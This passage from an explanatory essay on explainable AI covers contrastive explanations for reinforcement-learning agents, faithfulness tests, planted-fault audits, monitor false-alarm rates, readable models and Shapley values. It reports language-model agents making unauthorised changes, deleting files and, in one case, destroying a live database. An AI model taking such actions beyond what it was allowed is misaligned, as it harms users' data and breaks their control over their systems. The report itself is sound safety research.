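1. Turn the question into an alternative policy by adding a bonus to the value of the actions the user asked about. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so that the agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour.
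2. Simulate both policies for a number of steps with a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Translate the simulated states and results into terms that people can understand, such as "at the goal" or "in a trap". Developers draw up the list of terms beforehand.
4. Report the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not under the alternative.

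The explanation can omit a harm if the transition model fails to predict it, if the developers' list has no term for it, or if both policies would cause it, because the comparison removes shared outcomes. Van der Waa and colleagues also suggest that the simulation can follow only the most probable course of events, which might leave out a harm with a probability of 40%.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) offers a related method, which subtracts the future an agent expects after its second-best action from the one it expects after its best action. The results were noticeably fuzzier for an agent with a deep neural network than for simpler agents, but they showed a similar intention.

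Reward decomposition splits the agent's value estimate into parts. The designers divide the reward into types, and the agent learns a separate value estimate for each type *c*. It chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(*s*, *a*) = sum of Q<sub>*c*</sub>(*s*, *a*) over all types *c*

A bar chart of the components of an agent's expected reward might show, for example, that a driving agent changed lanes mainly because it expected to go faster. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prefer this to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter. The agent uses the decomposed values to choose its actions, whereas a saliency map computed after training may not match how the agent decides. But the chart has bars only for things that the designers reward or penalise.

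Policy summaries give a more global explanation. Since nobody can watch an agent in every possible state, a summary shows its behaviour in a few selected ones. A method called HIGHLIGHTS selects them by importance, which in its original form is

importance(*s*) = highest Q(*s*, *a*) − lowest Q(*s*, *a*)

where the highest and lowest values are over all the actions available in that state. A state matters if the agent expects the best action to earn much more than the worst. However, these are the agent's own estimates. If its reward does not depend on the vase, the moment before the vase breaks gets no extra importance, and the summary may well leave it out.

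### A vase on the shorter route

Consider a robot with two routes to its goal. It earns 10 for arriving and loses 1 for every step. Route A takes four steps and route B takes six:

value of A = 10 − 4 = 6

value of B = 10 − 6 = 4

The robot takes route A, on which it has a 0.9 probability of breaking a vase. Breaking it does not affect the reward.

Suppose a robot plans to take route A, which passes a vase, and its owner asks why it is not taking route B. If the robot's transition model includes the vase, and its list of outcomes includes breaking it, the robot could answer, "Route A reaches the goal two steps sooner. It has a 90% chance of breaking the vase, and route B has none." The owner can then send the robot along route B. If the model does not include the vase, the robot can only answer, "Route A reaches the goal two steps sooner." Both answers are faithful to the model that produced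 them. But the robot would give the second answer even if there were no vase, so the owner cannot conclude from it that the vase is safe.

Reward decomposition gives the same chart in both cases, with +10 and −4 for route A and +10 and −6 for route B. The chart includes the vase only if someone has set a penalty for breaking it. With a penalty of 5 and a model that predicts the breakage, the expected value of route A falls to 10 − 4 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5. The robot now prefers route B, and a third bar of −4.5 for route A shows why. Any penalty above 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2, would have changed its choice. But a designer who sets this penalty already knows about the danger. The encyclopedia entry *Negative side effects*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, points out that an effect designers build into the objective is part of the specification and no longer a side effect in the original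 sense.

Expected consequences are therefore more useful than a breakdown of the reward for finding harms that nobody thought of. But training does little to preserve an agent's ability to predict things that do not affect its reward. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* that such agents' transition models (also called world models) are prone to forget dynamics that do not bear directly on the policy. A robot whose reward does not depend on vases might gradually lose the ability to predict that they break. No explanation of the robot would then reveal the harm, even though it came from an omission in the objective. For this reason, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise want researchers to work more on models that learn more effects of an action than the task requires.

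### Tests with people

Singh and colleagues tested a contrastive method in which the user names the action they expected, and a second model generates a picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to choose it. Seventy people watched videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee properly in a fictional world where the recipe might include lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. All participants saw four snapshots of the robot, and 37 chosen at random also saw what the robot had expected at each moment. Participants identified the cause of each failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

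People given the explanation found the cause in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for the others, and took no longer. The gain varied widely between scenarios. When the researchers had moved an essential object, 86% found the cause with the explanation and 33% without it. When they had removed an object that the recipe did not need, only 27% and 3% did. The researchers had deliberately trained the robots to be brittle, and one of the four snapshots always showed the moment the robot went wrong, which an owner would have to find without help. The study concerned failures at the task, so its results may not carry over to side effects that leave the task intact.

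Septon and colleagues tested reward decomposition and HIGHLIGHTS, separately and together, with 127 people for a driving game and 159 for Pacman. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent put first, or whether it was indifferent. They saw scenes chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without bars showing the decomposed rewards. The bars improved people's answers in both games, but HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman. Combining the two was not significantly better than using the bars alone, although it seemed to help when the two rewards were close. For example, one driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both kinds of explanation compared these rewards correctly 55% of the time, versus 44% for bars with random scenes, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for random scenes alone.

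These results agree with an earlier experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), in which reward bars significantly improved people's understanding of an agent, while the benefit of saliency maps was not statistically significant. But people can understand an agent's goals without knowing what damage it will cause. All the driving agents in Septon and colleagues' study lost points for crashing, yet the bars covered only the three positive rewards, so even a participant who read them perfectly could have learned little about how the agent weighed a crash.

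One remedy is to estimate danger separately. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2024) showed people two estimates for an agent's action, its expected task reward and its risk of safety violations. They divided 270 participants into nine groups of 30, who saw a navigation agent under attack, first without protection and then with one of three safety mechanisms. Some groups saw the two numbers for individual risky moments, others saw a graph summarising the whole policy, and others saw a graph that included the numbers. In each group that saw a graph, between 70% and 90% of participants correctly identified the safer agent. Among those who saw only the numbers, 93% did so for one safety mechanism and 77% for another, but only 40% for the third, where guessing would have given about 50%. Numbers for individual moments can evidently mislead people about the agent as a whole. The risk estimate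 also covers only the violations that developers have defined, which in this case were collisions.

Contrastive explanations are not always better than complete ones for predicting what an agent will do. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested how well people could predict an agent's next move in a maze. Participants saw either all the agent's actions or only its departures from a simple policy they had memorised. The complete explanations generally worked better when they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. The sample was selective, because the analysis excluded 36 of the 87 recruits for failing the practice questions. Still, the result weakens the case for explaining only how two plans differ, and an explanation of side effects that did this would also hide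 any harm that both plans cause.

### Damage by language-model agents

Agents built on language models now work in people's inboxes, calendars and file systems. Any unintended damage they do there results directly from a deployed system's actions, as ETO's definition requires. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) measured how often such damage occurs in simulated office work. The benchmark has 201 tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's actions and flags any change not on the list. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. In another, the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but there are two, so the agent should ask which one.

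Eleven models each attempted every task once. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and about half of those runs had effects visible outside the organisation. Violations were most common with ambiguous requests, occurring in 38.8% of runs, although the instructions told the models to ask when a request was unclear. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but this falls to 4.1% when ambiguous tasks are excluded. The benchmark sets no goal for those tasks and automatically counts them as successes.

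A model could succeed often and still make many unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Newer models have come out since, so the individual rates may already be out of date. The benchmark measures breaches of permission rather than harm, and some breaches, such as an extra comment on a ticket, may do no damage. Counting only changes visible to outsiders lowers the overall rate of unauthorised changes to 7.6%.

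The models received the complete starting state of the mailbox, calendar and tickets with each task, so they had the relevant facts. The agents made each change through an explicit command, such as replying to a particular email, so a user who saw the commands beforehand could have caught many of the mistakes. In a smaller study on 115 of the tasks, a structured preview of the intended changes significantly reduced violations for only one of three models. A policy of asking for confirmation cut violations by 52–71%, but it lowered the success rate by 13–17 percentage points.

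Effects on files are harder to foresee. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 incidents and exploits involving agents with access to file systems. In 44% the agent wrote to files, for example by replacing source code with placeholders, and in 39% it deleted them. In 42% the harm extended beyond the project to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Because the collection includes only things that went wrong, it cannot show how often agents cause damage. Neither users nor agents could reliably recognise what a command would do to the files. This limits the use of plans as explanations, because a person can approve a list of commands without understanding its consequences.

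Many of these failures resemble the case of the robot and the vase. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports a deliberate search for harmless requests that lead agents to do damage. When a user asked for a tidy spreadsheet but didn't ask to keep the original data, agents overwrote values or permanently deleted rows. Other agents emptied whole folders to get a clean start, or deleted the originals so that only one finished version remained. Like most requests, the user's didn't say what to preserve. An explanation such as "this will delete the originals" would reveal the problem if it came before the deletion.

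In July 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, according to the Russian trade-press report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The headline quotes the agent's later message that the database was gone and that the agent was to blame. Backups saved only part of the data. Asking the agent for its plan beforehand might not have helped, since it would presumably have described a harmless operation on a test database. The user would have needed the database's actual address and enough time to check it. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

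## How to tell whether an explanation is true of the system

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, even if it gets facts about the world wrong. For example, the agent that destroyed a live database mistook it for a test copy, so if it had described its plan as clearing out test data, that explanation would have been faithful. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing.

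In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that researchers often confuse whether an explanation is plausible with whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning that the model never used.

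*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives hypothetical examples of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful and one that is faithful but not plausible. In the first, a language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which reassures the doctor, but it actually relied on the weekday of the appointment. In the second, a student asks for the value of 5!, and the model may have memorised the answer, 120. Telling the student so would be faithful but useless, whereas showing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 would help even if the model never did that multiplication.

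Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Explanations can also improve people's decisions without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

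Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers test for things that should be true if an explanation is faithful. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

### Randomising the model

A basic test is whether the explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to image saliency maps from various methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change. They also trained a new network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images,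 and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Some methods passed, but the maps from one called Guided Backpropagation stayed the same even when the whole network was random. They still looked sensible because they traced the outlines of objects, much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. Someone who saw the outline of a bird could easily take it as evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

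The test can rule a method out but cannot show that it is faithful, because a map could change with the weights and still be wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore describes passing it as a necessary condition. Random networks are also a useful control for newer methods. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that a popular score for how well people could interpret a language model's internal features was often similar for trained and random models. A high score is thus weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

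### Deleting the important features

If a saliency map marks the pixels that matter most, deleting them should change the output more than deleting others. But an image with holes in it is unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on a network that classified 76.68% of test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the necessary information, so the original network must have failed largely because the damaged images were unlike its training data.

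Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain. Researchers delete the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from both the training and the test images, train new networks on the result, and check whether accuracy falls further than after random deletion. But the retrained network is not the one that needs explaining. If an X-ray model relies on a hospital's mark, a new network trained without the mark may learn to diagnose from the lungs and lose little accuracy. This would wrongly suggest that the mark had not mattered to the original model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the procedure is biased towards blurry maps.

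If the model is not retrained, the result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods with various replacements, such as zeros, average values and noise, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this can happen even for a linear model. None of the existing replacements they tested removed the information while keeping the images realistic, though one they designed did better. A developer could choose the replacement that makes a favoured method look best. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cites a deliberately wrong method that outscored leading ones on existing measures.

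A deletion test is more convincing when the edit is small and realistic. Painting over a hospital's mark with ordinary background leaves a normal-looking X-ray, so if the diagnosis changes, the mark is probably the reason. Even then, the test shows that the output depends on the mark, but not how the network uses it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that maps optimised for deletion tests kept their high scores even after researchers disabled the internal features behind the original prediction.

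### Intervening inside the network

To test an explanation of a network's internals, researchers change the activations of the part thought to produce a behaviour. In ablation, they replace those activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs and check whether the behaviour disappears. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the second run's behaviour changes to match the first. Suppose a loan model approves one application and refuses another that differs only in the applicant's religion. If that part of the network carries the religious information that decides the outcome, copying its activations from the approved application into the refused one should turn the refusal into an approval.

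Ablation can make an important part look unimportant, because other parts may compensate for its loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It scores the correct name above the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and three components help it do so. Removing all three lowers the margin by only 0.28, or about 11%, because eight backup components compensate. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

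Because of such redundancy, ablation and patching can give conflicting results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that patching any one of several parts may flip a decision even though removing any one of them changes nothing. A part may therefore matter even if removing it has no effect, and a successful patch does not prove that the part is the only cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the evidence as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Researchers also need a control, since any large disturbance might change the output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a random change of the same size in the same place as its control.

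Interventions can also confirm a false explanation if researchers have too much freedom in interpreting the activations. Researchers often propose a simple algorithm that the network might follow, then search for a mapping between its steps and the activations. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed very flexible mappings in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the results of their interventions matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such mapping exists between any network and any algorithm. Passing such a test therefore means little unless researchers restrict the mapping, for example to linear functions.

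### Predicting new outputs

Researchers can also test an explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's behavior. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. In a related test, they read the explanation of one decision and predict the model's answers to altered versions of the input. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind in which language models' explanations of their own answers often led people to wrong predictions. A fair test needs a control group that sees no explanations, because people can guess many outputs from common sense.

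Two different explanations may lead to the same predictions on the inputs tested. If nearly all the X-rays with a hospital's mark come from sick patients, "the model relies on fluid in the lungs" will predict its outputs about as well as "the model relies on the mark". To tell the two apart, testers need images of healthy lungs with the mark and sick lungs without it, which they are unlikely to think of making unless they already suspect that the model relies on the mark.

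### Planting a fault

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a fault into a model themselves. A planted-fault test of a method for explaining X-ray models might go as follows:

1. Stamp a small mark on most of the training images that show pneumonia and on few of the others.
2. Train one model on these images and a twin on the same images without the mark.
3. Check that the fault is really there. Adding the mark to a healthy patient's image should make the first model predict pneumonia and should not affect the twin.
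4. Give both models to people who will apply the explanation method, without telling them what the fault is or which model has it.
5. Count how often they find the fault, and how often they report one in the twin.

Because the experimenters know the answer, they can count both missed faults and false alarms. They still need the third step because the model may have learned to ignore the mark, in which case an explanation that left out the mark would be correct.

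Artificial data with a known structure offers a similar check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. They tested whether sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features people might be able to interpret, could recover the known ones. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Yet these designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a fairly good result. This is worrying for safety because a feature tied to a rare fault may well be rare itself.

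Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Experimenters tend to plant a single strong fault with a clear cause, and the training that installs it may leave traces that a natural fault would not. A natural fault may be weak, spread over many parts of the network, and mixed up with legitimate reasons for the same decision. A test's realism can greatly affect its results. Korznikov and colleagues' fourth design recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but only 43% when their frequencies varied.

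The main reply is that an easy test is still informative when a method fails it, because a method that misses a strong planted fault is unlikely to find a faint natural one. Experimenters can also make the test harder by planting weaker or rarer faults, or several at once. Better still, they can use a natural fault already discovered by other means, such as an accident investigation, and give the old model to a team that has not heard about it. The reply is a convincing defence of the tests, but a pass is still less informative than a failure, because it shows only that the method can find faults of roughly the kind and strength tested.

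### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating explanations of a network's internals. They argue that researchers often report selected examples, leave out comparisons with simpler methods, and focus more on whether people understand an explanation than on whether it is faithful. Their framework has five dimensions, each with several possible measures.

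| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when researchers intervene? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter, such as rewording the input? | Agreement between runs with different random starting points |
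| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts ÷ normal performance) |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Correct predictions with the explanation minus correct predictions without it |

Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five measures, along with failures and comparisons with baselines, because no single measure is enough. For example, the three components in GPT-2 small would have a necessity score of 1 − 2.29 ÷ 2.57, or about 0.11, even though they help to produce the name in the intact model. Their sufficiency score, which is the performance with only the identified parts active divided by normal performance, could be quite different. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary, that a method's results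 depend on the task, and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

The framework is most useful for checking an explanation of a behaviour researchers have already chosen to study, because its protocol starts by specifying that behaviour. But safety work often starts earlier, before anyone knows there is a fault.

### What a safety use requires

An auditor looking for adverse side effects cannot list them all in advance. A probe for religion will not detect that a loan model penalises applicants from a certain postcode. She needs a method that can find faults nobody suspected, so when the method is tested on a model with planted faults, the people applying it should not know what those faults are.

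The method should also find more faults than testing outputs would with the same time and money. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment, comparing the decisions was enough to reveal the religious bias. If a team with explanations finds only the faults that a team without them finds, the explanations have not improved detection, though they might still help developers locate the cause. Explanations are most likely to improve detection when a fault appears only on inputs that testers are unlikely to try.

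Finally, the method must rarely raise false alarms. When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate can determine whether a method is usable, but it is not among the example measures in Barez and colleagues' framework.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000,000 decisions, of which 100 are faulty. A monitor, an automatic check that flags suspect outputs, reasoning or activations, catches 90% of the faulty decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones:

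true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Only about one alarm in 112 is real, because sound decisions outnumber faulty ones by 9,999 to 1. Even if the monitor caught all 100 faulty decisions, still just under 1% of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one sound decision in 11,000.

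A small test cannot establish such a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 sound decisions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 3,000 false alarms in the bank's million decisions. A test can also mislead if its share of faulty decisions differs from the bank's. If half the test decisions were faulty, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

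The monitor may still be worth having. Reviewers would read 10,089 decisions instead of a million and find 90 of the 100 faulty ones. At five minutes each, this would take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks for one person working full-time. Automatically blocking every flagged decision would be much worse, because it would wrongly hold up 9,999 customers. A second monitor with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged cases, would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones if the two monitors' errors were independent. In practice, both monitors might well be wrong about the same unusual applications.

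The same arithmetic applies to searching a network for faults before deployment. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 73,728 features on one small language model. If ten of those features were linked to a fault, a search with the monitor's error rates would flag nine of them and about 737 unrelated features.

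## Readable models, feature attributions and counterfactuals

In the best-known case of an explanation keeping a dangerous medical model away from patients, the researchers had trained several kinds of model on similar records. One was simple enough to read, so they needed no special explanation method.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large healthcare project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method based on a weighted sum. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient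 who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

A less accurate system expressed what it had learned as rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. A model that used this pattern to decide on admissions would have sent asthmatics home without that care.

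More testing on the same kind of records would not have revealed the danger. The asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, so treating asthma as protective would have improved the model's score.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They therefore abandoned the neural networks and continued with logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see its negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

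Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a more flexible kind of readable model. A generalised additive model adds up one contribution from each feature:

g(E[*y*]) = *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

E[*y*] is the expected outcome, here the probability of death, and *g* converts it to a scale on which the contributions add up, here the logarithm of the odds. The constant *b* is the baseline, and each *f* is a curve fitted during training. A linear formula, like the salary model, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each feature's whole effect is in its own curve, so people can draw the curves and check them one at a time.

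About one patient in ten in the pneumonia data died, which corresponds to baseline log-odds of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds roughly 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else about the patient raises or lowers the risk, the total is −0.85, or a 30% probability of death.

Caruana and colleagues' version had a curve for each of 46 features, plus ten terms for pairs of features, drawn as heat maps. Its AUC on 4,352 test patients was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two kinds of model that combine many decision trees. The differences are small, but the readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque ones in this comparison. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, reports that it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

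The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Its users could delete the asthma term or redraw it by hand. Deleting a term does not shift the average prediction, because each term averages zero over the training patients. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, probably for the same reason, and nobody had noticed either in the earlier study. An odd curve for heart rate led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant that it was not measured or was assumed to be normal.

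Even readable models have limits. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, not causes, and that adding or removing a feature can change the others. Their second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, used 3,956 features and had more than 4,000 terms, so they illustrated it with the six most important terms for each of three patients. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, also note that additive models become harder to interpret as variables are added. Readers also need enough subject knowledge to recognise when a curve looks wrong. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they know that asthma is dangerous, but they might have missed a curve with the wrong shape for an obscure blood test.

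### Whether to explain opaque models at all

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should stop relying on after-the-fact explanations for decisions about health or liberty. She says such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the original only 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot tell which explanations to trust.

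Even a model that closely imitates another may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and claimed that the score depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not. ProPublica's model therefore could not show whether COMPAS uses race. Rudin does not claim to know how COMPAS works, which is a trade secret.

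Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If people mistype 1% of them, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73%. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

Rudin therefore rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions much more. Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing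 an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

One reply is that readable models do sometimes predict less well. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) predicted when intensive care patients were ready to come off a mechanical ventilator. A convolutional neural network reached an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. That is a large gap, although they did not try an additive model with flexible curves, and Rudin would want to see whether better data preparation closed it.

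Another reply is that good explanations can make up for a model's opacity. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from a method's explanations and measures its accuracy. The opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, a readable additive model 0.900, and a predictor built from the opaque model's explanations 0.895. The paper concludes that users could keep the more accurate model and lose little of what the readable one would have shown them. But this does not answer the COMPAS objection, because the predictor can be accurate without using the same features in the same way as the original model.

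The evidence does not support a general rule about whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability, and found that readable models were not inherently easier for people to explain. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows how, in theory, each possible relationship between accuracy and interpretability can arise. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls the general trade-off a false dichotomy, but accepts that making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy.

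Rudin's weaker rule seems reasonable for a bank or a court, since trying a readable model first takes little effort compared with the harm a mistake could do. The rule helps less with X-rays, where the inputs are pixels instead of meaningful columns. Rudin believes designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but hospitals already use models that lack it. People need other methods to find out what those models rely on.

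### Dividing the credit between a lesion and a mark

To illustrate how researchers compute feature attributions, suppose a model for detecting pneumonia responds to two features of an X-ray, a lesion in the lung and a hospital's mark, and reports pneumonia if its output is above 0.5.

| Features in the image | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | No pneumonia |
| Lesion only | 0.30 | No pneumonia |
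| Mark only | 0.60 | Pneumonia |
| Lesion and mark | 0.70 | Pneumonia |

The model is dangerous because it misses patients who have a lesion but no mark and flags healthy patients who have a mark. Yet it may seem to work well in the hospital that supplied the training data.

For the image with both features, the output is 0.60 higher than with neither, and the question is how to divide this increase between them. Adding the lesion to an empty image raises the output by 0.20, but adding it to an image that already has the mark raises it by only 0.10. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, resolve this by averaging over every order in which the features could be added:

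φ<sub>*i*</sub> = sum over all sets *S* of other features of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here φ<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of feature *i*, *n* is the number of features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those features are present. The part with factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of ½:

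lesion = ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.15

mark = ½ × (0.60 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.45

The scores add up to 0.60, and the mark's score is three times the lesion's. Anyone who saw these scores would have good reason to distrust the model.

The number of sets doubles with each new feature, so ten features have 1,024 sets and the 46 in the pneumonia records have about 70 trillion. A popular method called SHAP therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of sets, or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP also needs a way to represent a "missing" feature. It usually substitutes values from other examples, known as the baseline.

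The choice of image also matters. If a patient at another hospital has a lesion but no mark, and the baseline images have no marks either, the lesion gets a score of 0.20 and the mark gets 0. The explanation highlights the lung, as a doctor would hope, but the model outputs 0.30 and misses the disease.

### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model around a single input. It works as follows:

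1. Create many altered versions of the input, for example by hiding parts of an image.
2. Run the original model on each version.
3. Give more weight to the versions that are closest to the input.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

If the four X-rays have equal weights, the best-fitting linear model has coefficients of 0.15 for the lesion and 0.45 for the mark, the same as the Shapley values. If LIME gives more weight to images close to the original, the coefficients move towards 0.10 and 0.40, the drops in output from removing only the lesion and only the mark.

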